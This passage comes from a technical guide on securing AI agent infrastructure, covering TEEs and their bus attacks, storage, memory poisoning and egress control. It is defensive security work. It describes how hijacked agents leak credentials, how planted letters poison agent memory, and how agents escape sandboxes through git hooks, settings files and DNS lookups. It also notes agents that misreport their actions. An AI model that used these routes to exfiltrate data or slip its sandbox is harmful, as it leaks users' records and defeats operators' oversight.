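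The length of a prompt reveals little by itself. A bigger concern for agents is that two cooperating programs could use the same effect to send about 8,500 bits per second from one partition to another. At that rate, an agent without network access could pass a 256-bit encryption key to a cooperating program in the other partition in a fraction of a second.

Attackers can also change data in memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells very often can disturb the charge in neighboring rows until a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known on ordinary memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first such flips on a GPU, eight on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card. The same tests produced none on an A100, which uses a different type of memory. Even a few flips can damage a model's accuracy or alter the tables that control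 access to memory.

Nvidia recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits. On these cards, ECC can repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three can pass unnoticed or lead to a wrong repair. This was enough against the early attacks, which rarely flipped more than one bit in the same 16 bytes. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to access the target rows much more often. On four Nvidia workstation cards, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off.

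With ECC on, an A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting an error, and in that time the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used this delay to gain administrator rights on a machine with ECC on.

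ECC is still worth turning on because it stops the weaker attacks, but tenants who don't trust each other should not take turns on these cards. An agent with GPU access could use the same method to attack its own host. The A100 result offers limited reassurance, because the attack in *GPUHammer* was much weaker than the one Lin and colleagues developed a year later.

### Trusted execution environments

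Clearing memory and separating caches protect tenants from each other, but the provider's software carries out both. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to protect a workload from that software as well. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version does this for a whole virtual machine.

A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's data whenever it leaves the chip for main memory, and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and which memory it gets, but it can't read the contents.

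With encryption alone, the hypervisor could replace a block of memory with an older encrypted copy, for example to restore a permission the owner had withdrawn. The processor therefore also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block. It checks the table on every relevant access and raises an error if the hypervisor has tampered with the memory.

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, called enclaves, so developers have to decide which parts go inside. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, which makes it much easier to move an existing agent into one. However, the deployer then has to trust all the software inside the virtual machine, including the guest kernel. Arm's older TrustZone divides a device into a normal and a secure area, and is common in phones and small devices.

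None of these processor features protects data in a GPU's own memory. Nvidia's confidential mode adds this protection on the H100 and newer GPUs, and works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The overheads in the table come from two benchmarks of TDX with Nvidia GPUs: *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

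| Technology | What it encloses | Data on a GPU | Loss of throughput when running a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of a program | Not protected | Not tested |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Only with Nvidia's mode | See the Nvidia rows |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Only with Nvidia's mode | Not tested |
| Arm TrustZone | A secure area of a device | Not protected | Not tested |
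| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Possible through an extension for attached devices | No commercial chip as of November 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 with TDX | GPU memory and the link to the processor | Protected | 15% to 17% |
| Nvidia B200 with TDX | The same, and the links between GPUs | Protected | 1% to 3% if tuned, 30% to 40% if not |

On the H100, confidential mode cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter model from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 994 to 820. Requests took 21% longer on the smaller model and 27% longer on the larger one. The larger model also reached its maximum load with fewer simultaneous requests. Wang and colleagues therefore advise reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first.

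The much better B200 result is probably due more to software than to the newer chip. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, found that calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed. The delay came from communication, because each command from the main processor to the GPU crossed an encrypted channel, which added about 12 microseconds. Confidential mode made a simulated model step with 181 separate commands take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and sent them together, the step took only 4% longer. Training on eight GPUs slowed down more, by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

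### An attested model server

Encryption keeps the provider out only if the deployer is connected to a protected machine. A dishonest provider could run an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Remote attestation lets the deployer check that the machine is protected before sending it any data.

Suppose the insurer wants to run an open model for its claims agent on Google Cloud. It could use the type of machine that Wang and colleagues tested, a TDX virtual machine with one H100. The insurer stores its private fine-tuned weights and the key to its records in encrypted form, and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The virtual machine gets that key in four steps.

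1. **Measure.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one byte. The GPU likewise records its firmware and whether confidential mode is on.
2. **Sign.** The processor puts the hash and its own firmware version into a signed statement. It also includes a random number that the insurer has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The GPU signs a separate report.
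3. **Verify.** The insurer checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and Nvidia, that the firmware is current, and that the hash matches the software it approved.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the insurer encrypts the decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine can open it. If anything differs, the insurer sends nothing.

The GPU's report matters as much as the processor's. *PAL\*M* (2026), which describes a way to attest properties of AI models, notes that a GPU comes under the virtual machine's protection only when the hypervisor assigns it directly. The virtual machine then has to check the GPU's report itself. Otherwise, it could send medical records to a GPU with confidential mode off.

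A machine's settings need checking too. Secure Boot stops a machine from starting unsigned software, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with it off. That doesn't affect a speed test, but the insurer should decide beforehand which settings are acceptable, and reject any machine that lacks them.

### Does this remove the need to trust the provider?

Asad and Grunseid describe the aim as letting an operator run a workload without being able to read or alter it. Fully achieving this would mean the insurer no longer has to trust its cloud provider, but it depends on several conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

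The chip maker has to keep its signing keys safe and write sound firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to break this condition on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware, ran their own code on that processor, and read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with the seed can sign false attestations for that chip. Firmware updates can close the original flaw, but they can't replace the seed, which is stored in the chip's fuses. Asad and colleagues accept that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

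The insurer also has to know which hash is the right one, since software with a back door, like a poisoned model, will pass if the insurer has approved its hash. This is hard when the provider also writes the model-serving software. Unless the insurer can inspect the source code and rebuild it to get the same hash, or pay an auditor to do so, it has to trust the provider about which hashes are good. The problem recurs with every update, because each one changes the hash. Attestation also describes the software as it was at start-up, so it won't reveal that an attacker took over a flawed program an hour later.

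Attackers can also get around the encryption through side channels. The virtual machine shares processor caches with the host, and the hypervisor can observe when the virtual machine pauses and how long its operations take. AMD and Nvidia have closed some of these channels. Nvidia's confidential mode, for instance, disables precise timers and performance tracing on the GPU. But the prompt-cache attack works even against a perfectly isolated model server, because the attacker only has to send ordinary requests and time the answers. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation among the open problems for confidential agents.

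Agents are harder to protect than simple chatbots because their data passes through more systems. The claims agent sends data to a records database, a payment system and perhaps a sandbox company, and the model server's TEE covers none of them. Each needs its own TEE and attestation, or the insurer has to trust whoever runs it. Forough and colleagues found no established framework for combining these protections to cover a whole agent.

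The most serious challenge came from attacks on the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory modules. In 2025 researchers published three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

All three exploit how current server TEEs encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the result with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up that variation, along with some protection against tampering, to support up to a terabyte on servers.

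Battering RAM changes the signals so that two addresses point to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker access to protected data. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, the interposer cost less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. It works on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap reads the signals without changing them. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, using an interposer built from second-hand parts.

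*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using equipment built for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack targets Intel's software as it signs a statement. To compute the signature, the software looks up entries in a table, and a secret number used in the signature determines which ones. The attackers record what each entry looks like when encrypted and watch which ones the processor reads. This lets them work out the secret number, and then the signing key, without breaking the encryption.

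With that key they could produce valid statements for machines that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads outside any TEE and still pass the check. The stolen key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. In the insurer's case, a verifier that accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor could therefore send its decryption key to an impostor. The attacker would need access to only one suitable server, which could be outside Google's building.

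Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. This makes the attack harder for a burglar or a visiting technician, but not for a dishonest provider, which already controls the host and is the adversary TEEs are supposed to exclude.

The chip makers do not intend to fix the problem on existing machines. In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published the day the attack became public, Intel kept physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on current processors through an update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

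Deployers can instead check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which several blockchain projects were adopting. One requires proof that the processor is in a known cloud data centre. The other is stricter and accepts only listed processors known to be in secure places. Both make sense for the insurer, but they rely on the provider to guard its buildings and staff.

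The original claim is therefore too broad. A TEE can protect the claims agent from the provider's hypervisor, its remote administrators and a criminal who steals their logins. It doesn't protect the agent from the company that houses the server, which in most clouds also runs the hypervisor. The insurer still has to trust the provider, though for less than before. That is a substantial improvement if stolen logins and careless administrators are more likely than a technician with an interposer.

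### Protecting everyone else from the agent

A TEE shields a hijacked agent as well as a trustworthy one and keeps the provider from seeing what the agent is doing, so protecting the outside world from an agent is a separate task. Running the agent's supervisor program in the same TEE doesn't help much, because an agent that takes over the guest kernel also takes over the supervisor. A supervisor on the host is exposed to the host's administrators and to an agent that escapes its virtual machine.

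*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the supervisor its own confidential virtual machine. The design, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November, uses Arm CCA. The agent and its tools run in one virtual machine, and the rules, credentials and logs are in another, called the Airlock. The processor's firmware keeps the two apart and keeps the host out of both.

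The agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has one channel for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the Airlock. When the claims agent queries the records database, the Airlock checks the address against its rules and opens the connection itself. The agent holds only a fake credential, which the Airlock replaces with the real one in approved requests. An agent that has taken over its own kernel can send any request, but the Airlock still checks each one. Before the agent can use these channels, the firmware removes any memory the agent shares with the host, and neither the agent nor the host can undo this.

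The Airlock also records every connection and file operation, and copies these records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger. An attacker who later takes over the Airlock can't erase the evidence of how they did it, except perhaps the last few seconds of file accesses and other minor records.

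The slowdown varies a lot with the type of work. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took 2.5 times as long. Network messages of up to about a kilobyte were no slower than messages between two programs in one virtual machine, but bandwidth between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51% to 70%.

These losses mattered less in complete tasks, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Turning on the external ledger raised it to 95 seconds. The claims agent would probably slow down only slightly, but the loss of bandwidth would noticeably slow an agent that copies large datasets.

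All these figures come from a small development board that imitates the missing hardware features in software. The researchers expect real CCA chips to be faster. Their experiments show that the prototype works and how fast it runs. They base their case for its security on an analysis of the design. The Airlock's own software is large, including a complete Linux kernel, and it still has to handle hostile requests without a mistake. Moving the design to Intel or AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

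Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and do not claim to close every hidden channel between the agent and a cooperating host. They also exclude misuse of permitted services, so the Airlock would supply the credential if a hijacked claims agent tried to make false payments.

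## Storage: protecting what the agent keeps between sessions

A server can clear its working memory when a session ends, but an agent's storage keeps files, notes, credentials and logs for weeks or years. If an attacker gets one false sentence into the claims agent's notes, the agent can reread it with every similar claim, long after the session in which it wrote the note.

Stored data needs confidentiality, integrity and recoverability, which is the ability to return to a correct earlier state. One measure rarely provides all three. Encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen disk but can't restore a deleted file. A backup can, but it gives the thief another copy to steal and preserves false notes along with true ones.

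| Stored item | Confidentiality | Integrity | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | As high as the records in them | Check before other software uses them | Low, since the agent can usually redo the work |
| Machine snapshots | Very high | Start machines only from approved ones | Low, if a clean image exists |
| Long-term memory and vector store | As high as the records behind them | High, since entries influence later decisions | High, with versions older than an undiscovered attack |
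| Credentials | Very high | Only the issuer may change them | Replace them, never restore old ones |
| Logs | High, since they quote the records | Very high | High, with a copy under a separate account |
| Model weights | High for private models, low for public ones | High | Low, if a verified copy exists elsewhere |

A snapshot that lets a virtual machine resume where it stopped includes the machine's working memory, so it can contain keys and passwords that nobody meant to save. Software can also often reconstruct much of the original text from the vectors in a vector store, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

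### Encryption and who holds the keys

If one key encrypted the whole archive, a leak of that key would expose everything, and replacing it would mean encrypting every file again. Storage systems therefore use layers of keys.

1. The storage software creates a random data key for this letter and encrypts the letter with it.
2. A separate key service encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves the service.
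3. The storage software saves the encrypted data key beside the encrypted letter and erases the readable one.
4. When an account asks for the letter, the key service checks that the account may use the master key. It then decrypts the data key, and the storage software decrypts the letter.

To replace the master key, the service only has to encrypt the small data keys again. To delete a letter, it can destroy every copy of that letter's data key, which makes the letter unreadable everywhere, even in old backups.

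Someone who takes the disk gets only encrypted letters and encrypted keys. But encryption at rest doesn't stop anyone who uses an authorised account, including a hijacked agent or an intruder with a stolen login, because the fourth step works for them too.

The cloud provider usually holds the master key by default. This protects against a stolen disk but not against a dishonest provider. Many providers also let customers manage a master key in the provider's key service. The insurer can then decide which accounts may use the key, see each use in a log and disable the key in an emergency. But the provider's software still decrypts the data, so the insurer has to trust it to follow these rules.

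The insurer can instead keep the master key on its own premises, so that the provider has to request each decryption. This lets the insurer refuse any request, but the agent stops if the insurer's key server fails, and the insurer loses its data if it loses the key. The provider's machines still handle readable data during use, unless keys are released only to an attested environment.

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores master keys and uses them internally. Either the provider or the customer can own one. It stops an intruder from copying the master keys, but an intruder who can send it requests can still use it to decrypt data keys.

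Separate master keys for memory, logs and claims records would let the insurer lock the agent's memory without cutting the claims department off from its records. Microsoft's *Define Isolation Requirements for Agent Infrastructure* recommends setting requirements for dedicated storage accounts, encryption keys and access controls for agent data.

Private model weights need their own encryption key in storage. A model the insurer has fine-tuned on claims may reproduce parts of those claims, so copying the weights can also leak medical data. Only the model server needs access to the file, and read-only access is enough. Before loading the weights, the server should check a signature from whoever approved them. Like attestation, checking the signature won't reveal a model poisoned before approval. Files in some older formats can run code when opened, so a format that holds only numbers is safer.

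### Separate stores or shared tables

A provider can give each customer a separate store, or keep all customers' data in one store and filter the results. A shared store costs less because the provider doesn't have to run a database for every small customer. But a vector store ranks passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of whether the customer has permission to see them.

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested a filter based on the user's permissions, using 300 invented documents from three tenants. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of attempts to find another tenant's documents returned at least one. With it, none did, and each search took about 19 milliseconds longer. The filter also stopped all 90 prompt injections, because it checks the account and ignores the wording of the question.

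A store that picks the closest passages from all tenants and only then filters out the forbidden ones may have nothing left to return. In the same study, a store of this kind found every relevant passage among 100 but only 0.2% of them among 50,000. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, reports the same fault in a shared test database, where searches came back empty once other entries filled the top results.

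Filtering after the search can also reveal hidden data. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed this on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For many queries, PostgreSQL first finds the matching rows and then checks whether the user may see them, so

response time ≈ time to search + time to check permissions on the matches.

A query that matches no records returns sooner because there is nothing to check. In the test, the attacker was a doctor allowed to see only one clinic's patients in a shared table of a million. The doctor asks whether any patient's social security number falls in a certain range, measures the delay, halves the range and asks again. About 30 correct answers narrow a billion possible numbers down to one. The attack recovered 99.99% of the numbers in two and a half hours with 40 million queries, and disk encryption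 made no difference to it. Finding one person's number takes far fewer queries.

The attack was much less accurate when the permission check was very quick, and limits on the number of queries would slow it down. Espiritu and Cash removed the leak by putting the clinic's identifier first in the index and rewriting the permission rule so that the database could use it. Neither change had any effect alone, but with both in place, PostgreSQL searched only the doctor's own section and the attacker's guesses were no better than chance.

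They did not test vector stores, but filtering in the same order can cause a simpler leak there. If an attacker asks for ten passages and receives three, seven of the ten closest to the question must be hidden. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) found that even an encrypted vector search can reveal which records it retrieves together, and that this can expose sensitive information about them.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), which covers a common standard for connecting agents to tools, suggests partitioning vector stores by tenant. This would keep the insurer's data separate from its competitors', as it should be. Keeping the insurer's own claimants' data separate from one another's is harder, because the agent needs earlier cases for comparison. The insurer could keep each claim's documents in a store that only that claim's session can open, and put only notes without identifying details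 in the memory shared across claims.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

Developers often pass a password to a program in an environment variable, a named value that the program receives when it starts. This is reasonable when the container runs only the developers' own code, but an agent can run a command that prints every variable. Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's testers also found tokens in code repositories, settings files and command histories.

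Blocking the network did not keep these secrets safe. The testers led agents through ordinary-looking tasks that kept failing, until the agents concluded that a secret was the cause and displayed it in the chat.

A credential broker is a program that keeps secrets outside the sandbox and can make calls for the agent, as Anthropic's proxy does. For tools that need to hold a credential, the broker can issue a token that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. Letting the broker make the call is safer because the sandbox holds no credential to steal. With either method, a hijacked agent can still make any request the broker permits, but the operator can cut off that one session without changing passwords elsewhere.

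### Files that other software acts on

The simplest integrity measure is a read-only mount, which attaches a folder so that the sandbox can read but not change it. The insurer could attach its fee schedule this way. But the agent has to write some data, and some of that data goes to trusted software outside the sandbox.

A coding agent can get its code to run outside its sandbox without breaking out, by writing the code to files that the developer's tools run later. Git, a program that records changes to code, can run small scripts called hooks whenever a developer saves a new version. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent with access to the project folder can write such a hook, which then runs on the host at the developer's next save. Hooks don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so the developer has to check them separately. A shared store of software packages can also carry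 code out of a sandbox.

Nvidia's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking every write by the agent to configuration files, with no exceptions for user approval. The block also has to cover files that don't exist yet. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws, reports that the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code didn't protect one settings file if it was missing at start-up. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file, and the commands in it would run outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

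The claims agent might write a nightly list of approved payments for the insurer's banking software. The banking software should accept the list only as plain text, because a spreadsheet can contain formulas and small programs. Each line should contain only a claim number and an amount, and the banking software should look up the account number in the customer database. The agent's file then can't run code or redirect money to a stranger. A correctly formatted line can still contain a wrong amount, so the software that checks payments has to compare each line with the claim.

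### Memory that the insurer can trace and correct

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six kinds of attack that plant false entries in agents' memories. On average, the attacks succeeded about half the time, and the agents later retrieved the false entries without checking where they came from. A memory store should therefore record who or what supplied each entry, when, and which earlier entries it builds on. It should also save each change as a new version and keep the old one.

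Provenance helps most when someone has to remove harmful entries. The developer of *memorywire* planted 30 of them in a store and compared seven ways of removing them. Scores ran from 0 to 1, based on how well each method removed the harmful entries, kept the good ones and prevented the harmful ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. Software that looks for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false entries were plausible sentences with nothing technically odd about them. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise genuine note without deleting the whole note. The developer also built the test, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

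Attackers can hide where a memory entry came from. If the agent summarises a claimant's letter, for example, the summary may list the agent as its source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. Its method gives an entry no more authority than the original source had, however often the agent rewrites it, and blocked all the attacks in the test. The method depends on the software labelling the original source correctly.

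The store has to delete cancelled entries or withhold them when the agent searches, because the agent may still act on an entry that is only marked as outdated. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems by giving them an old rule and its replacement. In one example, the cancelled rule let one employee transfer up to a million dollars. None of the systems enforced the cancellation in every case. Two returned both rules and ranked the old one first, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

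Deleting an entry has to include deleting everything derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indexes, learned skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files among the things a rollback should cover. Deleting this widely can destroy a lot of good material. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deletes every memory derived from a deleted source. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the loss was 3.8%. An agent that writes short notes, each drawn from few sources, is therefore much easier to repair.

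### Logs that the agent cannot change

Investigators can rely on provenance records only if the attacker could not rewrite them. The harness and the credential broker should write the logs from outside the sandbox, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. In *memorywire*, the log is append-only only because the program has no command to delete from it. The log is stored in an ordinary database file, so anyone who can write to that file can erase entries with another program.

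Some storage services can lock a file until a set date and refuse any request to delete it before then. Operators can also put a hash of the previous entry in each new log entry, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link in the chain. An attacker who controls the whole file could recalculate the chain, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. If a hijacked agent misreports its actions, the log will still preserve the false report, so the broker should record the calls it actually makes.

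### A poisoned memory, discovered after nine days

On 19 March, the insurer discovers a false rule in the claims agent's memory. A letter attached to a claim said that invoices from one clinic need no second check, and the agent saved this as company policy at 3 pm on 10 March. The system takes a snapshot of the memory at 2 am every day.

| | Snapshots kept for 7 days | Snapshots kept for 30 days |
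|---|---|---|
| Oldest snapshot | 13 March | 18 February |
| Latest clean snapshot | None | 10 March, 2 am |
| Repair with good provenance | Remove the rule and everything derived from it from the current memory | Restore the clean snapshot and add back later notes that don't depend on the rule |
| Repair without provenance | Erase the memory and rebuild it from the claims files | Restore the clean snapshot and lose more than nine days of notes |
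| Payments undone | None | None |

With seven days of snapshots, every copy contains the false rule. The insurer should decide how long to keep snapshots based on how long an attack might go unnoticed, as well as the price of storage. Keeping seven daily and four weekly snapshots would be a cheaper compromise. A weekly snapshot from 8 March would have been clean, and restoring it would have lost only two more days of notes than restoring the one from 10 March.

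Before restoring anything, the insurer should suspend the agent's payments, save the poisoned memory as evidence and replace any credentials the agent could use. An old snapshot can also bring back data that people have since deleted. If a claimant had the insurer delete their data on 14 March, the snapshot from 10 March still contains it. The survey by Lin and colleagues therefore requires a rollback to apply current deletions and access rules to the restored memory.

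The snapshot does not include the payments. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring an agent does not generally restore payment systems, mailboxes or other outside services. The restored agent has no memory of the correct payments it made after 10 March, so it may make them again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of the same risk and found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any form of rollback.

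Payment systems can prevent duplicates by refusing a second payment with the same reference number. The harness should derive this number from the claim rather than from the agent's request, which may be worded slightly differently when the agent repeats a step. The harness should also keep the list of completed payments outside the memory it restores.

The insurer then has to go through every payment to the clinic since 3 pm on 10 March. It can cancel those still waiting in its own system. For those already sent, it can ask the bank to return the money, deduct the excess from the clinic's later invoices or go to court. If the recipient has withdrawn the money and disappeared, the insurer will probably have to bear the loss.

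## Networks: limiting what the agent can reach and who can reach it

A thief gains little from the claims agent's records until they leave the insurer's systems, and a remote attacker needs some connection to the agent. Network rules can restrict both the transfer of records and the connection. Traffic around an agent runs in three directions, each with its own requirement.

| Direction | Example | Requirement |
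|---|---|---|
| Outward, to the internet | Code in the sandbox downloads a hospital's invoice | The sandbox reaches only the destinations its task needs, and every other connection fails |
| Sideways, to internal systems | The agent queries the records database | Each program connects only to the services it needs, and both sides prove who they are |
| Inward, from users and other agents | A claims clerk asks about a case | The agent accepts only callers it can identify, and does nothing for them that they may not do themselves |

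### Following one request out of the sandbox

Podala Narasimha explains why outward traffic deserves the strictest rules. A hijacked agent usually does serious harm only if one session combines text from strangers, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The claims agent has to read letters from claimants, and it can't work without access to sensitive data or powerful actions, but its connections to the outside are easier to restrict.

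In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences rely on detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but these came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the outgoing request or keeping the file out of Claude's reach would have prevented this.

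Suppose the claims agent's code has to download an invoice from a hospital's billing site. Under default-deny egress control, which blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule allows it, the request goes through six steps.

1. The code has the site's name, but computers connect to numerical addresses. The sandbox can't look up names itself, so it gives the name to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it.
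2. A firewall lets the sandbox connect to the proxy and nowhere else. A program that ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly gets an error.
3. The proxy compares the request with a list of permitted sites, pages and actions. The list might allow downloads from the billing site but no uploads.
4. The proxy connects to the site and checks its certificate, a signed file that proves which site has answered.
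5. The proxy acts as a credential broker and adds the insurer's password for the billing site.
6. The proxy logs which sandbox asked for what and whether it allowed the request, then passes the invoice back.

Anthropic's guide to secure deployment recommends a similar arrangement. Both the firewall and the proxy are necessary because a firewall can't distinguish installing a software package from sending stolen data to an attacker, since both are encrypted connections to the same port at some address. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a security layer for coding agents that therefore blocks all outside connections except those to the proxy. The proxy then allows or refuses each request based on its action, web address and content.

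The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to see all this. The operator makes the programs in the sandbox trust certificates that the proxy issues. The programs then encrypt their requests to the proxy, which reads them and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. This takes some work because programming languages and package managers often keep their own lists of trusted certificates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that several of them had to be configured separately. A proxy that doesn't decrypt has to rely on the site name that the program gives it, and Anthropic's guide warns that code can exploit this to reach sites that aren't on the allowed list.

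The proxy is also a valuable target because it handles decrypted medical records and holds passwords. The filter itself may have flaws. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that agents could bypass the network filter of a widely used sandbox (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

An operator can test the rules before relying on them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents behind such a proxy. Before each run, a test program tried to get around every restriction, for example by connecting directly to an IP address. If any attempt succeeded, the agent didn't start.

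### Destinations that need their own rules

Name lookups need a rule because each one sends a message outside the sandbox. Name servers forward the lookup until it reaches the server responsible for that name, which may belong to an attacker. A sandbox that blocks all other connections but allows lookups is therefore not isolated. BeyondTrust (2026) found this gap in a cloud code sandbox that Amazon had advertised as having no external access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a similar weakness in ChatGPT's code environment. Amazon and OpenAI have fixed these problems, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the one in ChatGPT. The proxy should look up only permitted names, and the sandbox should have no other way to make lookups.

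The address that a lookup returns also needs checking, because the owner of a domain name can point it to a different machine, even one inside the insurer's network. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result. This prevents a later switch, but large services often change their addresses, so an agent could lose access to a site it needs during a long session. Davidovich and colleagues' proxy instead checks that the address it gets is not in a forbidden range.

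Requests to the cloud metadata service, which can return credentials, never reach the internet, so a rule about internet traffic doesn't cover them. The proxy must also refuse these requests, because it often runs on its own cloud machine and an agent could otherwise use it to fetch that machine's credentials. Davidovich and colleagues block the metadata address and all private address ranges.

Sites with several uses are harder to handle because the agent needs them and an attacker can use them too. Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork, for example, needs access to Anthropic's own servers. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the servers were on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now describes each entry on the list as a "capability grant", since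 it permits everything that anyone can do at that site. Its new proxy accepts only requests with the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model on programming tasks, gives a less obvious example. Some tasks needed a public service that distributes packages for the language Go. The service also supplied later versions of the code the model was supposed to fix, which could contain the answers. Rules that allow or block whole sites can't separate these uses, so the proxy also has to check which page the agent requests and what it does there.

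Pirch and colleagues point out that agents can send data by email or messaging apps as well as by web request, so the same limits should apply to the accounts an agent may contact. They found only one agent, NemoClaw, that applied network filtering this widely. A hijacked claims agent might put one person's diagnosis in a letter to someone else, and the insurer's mail server would deliver it. Egress control can't detect that the letter is wrong, so the program that sends letters has to check the recipient and the claim number.

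### Dividing the internal network

Without internal barriers, an attacker who takes over the claims sandbox could try to attack every machine in the company. Segmentation divides the network into zones and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the zones for agents and sandboxes block all traffic in both directions by default. Rules then let the agent reach a name server, a gateway and the model, but not the interface that controls the cluster. To change something in the cluster, the agent has to send a request to a tool server behind the gateway, which holds the credentials and can reject the request.

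For the insurer, this could mean that the sandbox can reach the proxy and a service that answers database queries, but not the payment system. Only the program that checks payments would have a route to that. For an agent in a public cloud, Anthropic suggests putting it in a private part of the network with no internet connection and using the provider's firewall to block everything except the proxy.

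Firewall rules identify a program by its address, which is weak evidence because other programs may run on the same machine or an attacker may take it over. Services can instead authenticate each other with mutual TLS. On an ordinary encrypted website, only the server presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the connecting program presents one too, and each side checks the other before sending any data. Podala Narasimha suggests issuing these certificates through SPIFFE, a standard for giving each program an identity that others can verify. The payment system could then refuse connections from every program except the payment checker, whatever their address.

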